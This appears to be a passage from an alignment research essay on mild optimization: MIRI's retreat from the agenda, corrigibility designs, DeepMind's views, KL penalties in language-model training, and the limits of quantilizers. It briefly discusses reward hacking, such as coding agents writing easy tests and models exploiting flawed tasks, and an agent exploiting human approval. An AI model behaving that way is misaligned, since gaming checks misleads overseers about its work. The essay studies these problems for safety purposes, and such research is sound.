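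A zero point based on ignorance also makes a poor restraint. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any particular 100-token answer is about 1,660 bits away from uniform guessing, whether it is a correct medical answer, a dangerous one or gibberish. A limit tight enough to exclude the dangerous answer would exclude nearly every useful one. References based on human behaviour separate these cases because, unlike an uninformed reference, they contain information about what people consider normal.

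## 2016 to 2026: why the work slowed

MIRI (2016) confirmed in August that it would split its research time between its older work on the theory of agents and the new agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, that included mild optimization, but the plan lasted less than a year.

By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff expected artificial general intelligence sooner than they had before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced a turn toward exploratory research that would stay private at least until late that year. It also graded progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Most of the new agenda fell under error tolerance and value specification. Nate Soares, who set MIRI's strategy, had forecast a 3 for each in 2016, but error tolerance earned a 1 and value specification a 2. He forecast a 1 for each in 2017. These forecasts reflected both how many hours MIRI planned to put in and how hard the problems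 looked.

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) then reported that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who had both co-written the agenda, had left. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still called the agenda's problems highly important, but said that work on them was "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other research. An outside reviewer wrote in *2018 AI safety literature review* that they had considered the 2016 change of direction a mistake, but found that most of MIRI's published work had stayed in the older style anyway. Mild optimization was one of eight topics in an agenda that probably never got half of MIRI's time for long. The public record may understate the effort, since from early 2017 on MIRI withheld many of its results.

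Later changes took MIRI further from the subject. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the directions begun in 2017 and quoted Soares's verdict that they had "largely failed". Those projects were separate from mild optimization, so their failure is not evidence about it. In 2023, according to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the institute put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought technical work very unlikely to succeed in time. In June 2024 its Agent Foundations team left to work independently. The team included Scott Garrabrant, who had proposed measuring optimization by the least disturbance needed. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough.

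Outside MIRI, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended *Optimisation Measures* in 2023 by saying they didn't plan to do more work on the problem "for now" and inviting others to take it up. MacDermott moved to a related question and published the maximum entropy measure of goal-directedness the following year.

### Who kept working on it

The work slowed unevenly. By May 2024, LessWrong's counterpart to the Arbital article on mild optimization listed 23 posts, the oldest from 2011. None were from 2016, 2020 or 2021, ten were from 2023, and three were from the first four months of 2024, two of them by the SatisfIA team. The list is a rough guide, because it relies on readers to label posts and includes some that only touch on the subject.

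*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one of the field's yearly surveys, gathers about 800 links from the twelve months to November 2025. Its entry on mild optimization lists four publications. The entry on sparse coding, a way of finding the concepts a neural network represents, lists 44, and the entry on AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of systems that may be hostile, lists 22. Each entry was based on only about two hours of work, and the survey surely missed some publications, but it would have had to miss many on mild optimization to account for the gap.

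Alex Altair's group is small for its share of the literature on measuring optimization. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* put it at one to ten full-time researchers, and a correction in the comments lowered that to about two, averaged over the year. Jobst Heitzig's laboratory pursues agents that don't maximize, partly through training programmes for new researchers. *My lab's small AI safety agenda* describes the pace of this work as slow and plans tests in applications such as autonomous vehicles. Some newer work uses a different label. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* presents actively avoiding "too much" as a stricter principle than mild optimization.

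Interest in the problems strong optimization causes has held up better than interest in defining it. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* has a heading for optimization pressure and the failures it causes. Researchers can study those failures by training longer, or by taking the best of more samples, without agreeing on how to define optimization pressure.

### Restraint built into the goal

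Recent corrigibility proposals mostly try to make restraint follow from an AI's goals. Yudkowsky made mild optimization a separate principle in his 2022 list. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) instead proposes training a language model toward the single overriding aim of empowering a designated person, the "principal", to understand, correct and control it. Harms works at MIRI, and Potham also worked with Heitzig on softly maximizing human power.

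One of their examples concerns effort directly. An AI notices that it uses more resources each day than it needs. It could drop to 80% of the current rate with no significant loss, or to 45% if it accepted becoming "sluggish and stupid". It reasons that its principal can spend saved resources later but can't recover spent ones, and that a capable assistant is more useful for making corrections. So it drops to 80% and asks whether that is the right balance.

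This reasoning requires neither a measure of optimization strength nor a reference distribution over actions. The AI judges how much effort is appropriate from its understanding of what the principal might need. If that understanding is right, this is better than a fixed limit because it adjusts to the case. But "empowerment" then has to remain a good goal even when pursued to the full. Potham and Harms plan to train some models on a formal metric of corrigibility, which would be a proxy like any other. They suggest that an imperfectly corrigible model might correct its own remaining faults, because doing so would empower the principal. Their paper proposes experiments to test such hopes but reports no results.

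Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (January 2026) presented a design with five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1>\dots>\alpha_5$ set so that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of the other four.

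This is why the task reward has to be bounded. If it lies between $-B$ and $B$, the most the agent can gain by cheating is $2B\alpha_5$. An impact of size $c$ therefore costs more than the task can ever return if

$$\alpha_4\,c>2B\,\alpha_5 .$$

With $B=1$, $\alpha_5=1$ and $\alpha_4=10$, an impact above 0.2 is never worth it. With an unbounded reward, no finite weight would be enough. The bound protects the order of priorities, but it doesn't make the agent mild, because the agent still maximizes its task reward within the other four limits. Like the AI with one car to paint, it would keep raising its chance of success whenever the extra effort didn't affect its impact score. This follows Soares and colleagues' older definition of corrigibility, whose last condition is that an agent nobody has switched off should "behave as a normal maximizer".

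The impact score does use a reference. It takes $k$ auxiliary quantities $u_i$, such as whether the power supply still works, and compares their expected values after the agent's action with their expected values had it done nothing at that step:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{no action}}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{action}}[u_i]\Big| .$$

If the action leaves one quantity unchanged and lowers another from 0.9 to 0.7, the impact is 0.1. The reference here is a forecast of the world rather than a distribution over actions, and the impact depends on which quantities the designers list.

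Nayebi's error bound shows how far this approach is from mild optimization. In the single-step version, the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon_{\text{planning}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}},$$

where the first term is how far the agent falls short of the maximum and the second is the largest error in its learned scores. Falling short of the maximum therefore *weakens* the guarantee. The safety lies in the objective, so an agent that pursues the objective half-heartedly may also defer half-heartedly. That is reasonable if the scores are accurate. But the bound takes the largest error over every possible history, and mild optimization is meant for proxies that are accurate on ordinary behaviour and badly wrong somewhere else. For such a proxy $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is large and the bound says little.

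### DeepMind's estimate of the cost

In 2020, Rohin Shah and Alexander Turner discussed how to express mild optimization in Flint's framework. Both later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025). Under "limited optimization", the plan describes satisficers and quantilizers as ways to limit the *amount* of optimization. Shah, Irpan and colleagues don't expect these to be worthwhile, because such designs restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong planning would be harmless.

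They cite no experiment for this forecast, and how much performance a quantilizer loses depends on how one measures it. A quantilizer gives up some proxy score by design. Where the proxy is flawed, it can do better than a maximizer on the true objective, as Carey's quantilizers did. But a company whose tests mostly reward the proxy would still see lower scores.

Shah and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One is for the agent to choose actions as if an adversary picked the circumstances in which it could have done better by the largest margin, which discourages overconfidence. The other is to shorten the agent's planning horizon during training. For example, a coding agent might write tests and then a program to pass them. If one reward covers both steps, the agent learns to write easy tests. If each step gets its own reward, and an overseer judges the tests by whether they look useful,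 the agent has no reason to make them easy. Shortening the horizon was the only method in the group that anyone had tried on frontier systems. It limits which consequences the agent optimizes for, so it needs neither a measure of how strongly the agent optimizes nor a reference distribution over its actions.

None of the three proposals provides a way to measure optimization without a reference. Potham and Harms avoid measuring optimization, Nayebi measures impact against inaction, and DeepMind sets the matter aside as too demanding.

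### Four explanations

Perhaps the work slowed because optimization strength can't be measured without a reference distribution. This can't explain MIRI's retreat, which came six years before anyone proved a result of that kind. It fits 2023 better, when MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel described their result as negative evidence about whether the information-theoretic approach would be fruitful. They also suspected that utility functions might already be the right concept, since a utility function measures optimization directly, while a probability has to be converted before it measures information. But their proposition takes a reference as given, so it only gives reason to expect less from one approach. The attempts from 2024 to 2026 are more discouraging than the proof, because they brought back a reference as a list of actions, a prior or a forecast.

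Reflective stability, rather than the lack of a measure, may be the real obstacle. A perfect measure wouldn't stop a mild agent from building a helper that isn't mild, which is why Yudkowsky asked for a decision rule rather than a number when he posed the other-izer problem. Nayebi's design supports this view in one respect, because it addresses successors without measuring optimization, using an auxiliary quantity that drops if the agent changes its own values. MIRI's grades are evidence against it. In 2017 MIRI reported significant progress on the "tiling" problem, which asks how an agent can trust successors built like itself, and scored that area 4 after forecasting 1. This was the area that advanced, though not for mild agents in particular. A measure would also be useful where engineers, not the AI, decide what gets built. Engineers still decide this in much of current practice, but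 they will do so less if AI systems take over AI research, which DeepMind's plan treats as a realistic possibility.

A third explanation is that pretrained language models removed the need for a measure without a reference distribution by providing a good enough reference. Developers already have a model trained to predict human text, and it assigns a probability to any answer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with a KL penalty for diverging from such a model, and the method became standard for training on human ratings.

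The reasoning models of 2025 weakened that argument. They learn largely from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DeepSeek kept a KL penalty for DeepSeek-R1, but at a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in its earlier mathematics model, and it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. In March 2025 a team led by ByteDance dropped the penalty from its published DAPO recipe, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral dropped it from Magistral in June, adding that it didn't justify the extra computation. Nvidia's ProRL, however, kept the penalty to stabilize long training runs, and also updated the reference periodically. DeepSeek-V3.2, in December, adjusted the penalty's strength by subject and found that mathematics needed little or none. The 2026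 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists removing the penalty among the common practices for reasoning models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these settings for their strongest models, so the evidence comes mainly from open models.

A reference that moves every few hundred steps limits how fast the model changes but not how far it changes in total, as with Garrabrant's measure. The recipes without a penalty still cap how much each update can change the odds of a word, but that cap doesn't limit the total change either.

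Developers who dropped the penalty trusted the checker and did not look for a reference-free limit to replace it. That trust may be justified for a mathematical answer, but a program that passes its tests can still be wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that such training made models exploit flawed tasks more often, but they didn't test whether a KL penalty would have prevented this. Convenience therefore explains fairly well why companies showed little interest before 2025. It doesn't explain the lack of interest in 2017, when the method was not yet in use for language models, or why the LessWrong list grew fastest in 2023, just as chatbots trained with KL penalties were spreading. If having a reference had removed the need for a reference-free limit, that need should have returned when developers dropped the penalty. In October 2025, *Take Goodhart Seriously* did argue for a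 principled limit on optimizing general-purpose AI.

Roger Dearnaley suggested another way the need might shrink. He argued in 2023 that an AI that learns people's values has to handle uncertainty well to be good at science, and that the same skill would keep it from relying too heavily on a flawed estimate of those values. More capable systems would then need less outside restraint. The argument applies only to systems that treat their objective as something to learn. A model trained to maximize a fixed score may exploit the score's flaws even if it can identify them.

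The last explanation is that too few people tried. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) called the aim of limiting an agent's power "somewhat under-explored". It partly blamed the habit of judging agents by how close they come to the greatest possible utility, which hides designs that work differently. In *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, Heitzig's team said it started because so few people were working on the problem. These researchers had some interest in calling their subject neglected, but the survey counts also show that few people worked on it.

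However, few researchers worked on the problem partly because it looked hopeless. The reasons organizations gave at the time were tractability in 2018, time in 2024 and cost in 2025. MIRI judged the problem's tractability after roughly a year of divided attention, which is short for a problem of this kind. In 2023, two people worked through the requirements and narrowed the options considerably in a pair of blog posts. On this record, lack of effort best explains the slow progress up to 2022. After that, effort recovered somewhat, and the problem's difficulty accounts for more of the missing progress.

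### Is avoiding a reference the wrong aim?

One could also conclude that researchers were right to leave the question alone. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Nobody has to inspect the apple, because the heap is good. With one rotten apple in 1,000, a random pick is bad 0.1% of the time, and a quantilizer with $q=1/10$ picks a bad one at most 1% of the time. If 200 are rotten, the same quantilizer may pick a bad one every time. Its optimization strength is about 3.3 bits in both cases. Only the heap, which is the reference distribution, has changed, so a measure defined without it would leave out what matters most. On this view, researchers should look for better reference distributions instead of trying to avoid them.

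The argument is strong where a good reference distribution exists, but weaker for tasks that no person can do. Suppose people would find a working design for some new machine once in $2^{40}$ attempts. A quantilizer that reliably produces such a design needs a $q$ of about $2^{-40}$, so its expected cost is guaranteed only to be at most about a trillion times the reference's. If a random human attempt causes a disaster one time in a billion, the bound on the probability of disaster is about 1,100, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

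Moving in stages doesn't by itself improve the guarantee. Ten rounds with $q=1/16$, each using the previous round's behaviour as its reference, multiply to the same $2^{-40}$. The guarantee improves only if people can check each stage and find good new reasons to trust it. DeepMind hopes for something similar. Its plan assumes that abilities will grow without large jumps, so that developers can test each generation before relying on the next.

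But a reference-free measure wouldn't necessarily make up for the lack of a trusted reference. Operators who knew that a machine's design took 40 bits of optimization, on whatever scale, still wouldn't know whether it was safe to switch on. They would need some way to judge the design itself. People can often judge work they couldn't have produced. Shah and colleagues give the example of a programmer who sees that a test covers an important case they hadn't thought of. They also concede that a sufficiently powerful agent could still exploit human approval of its work.
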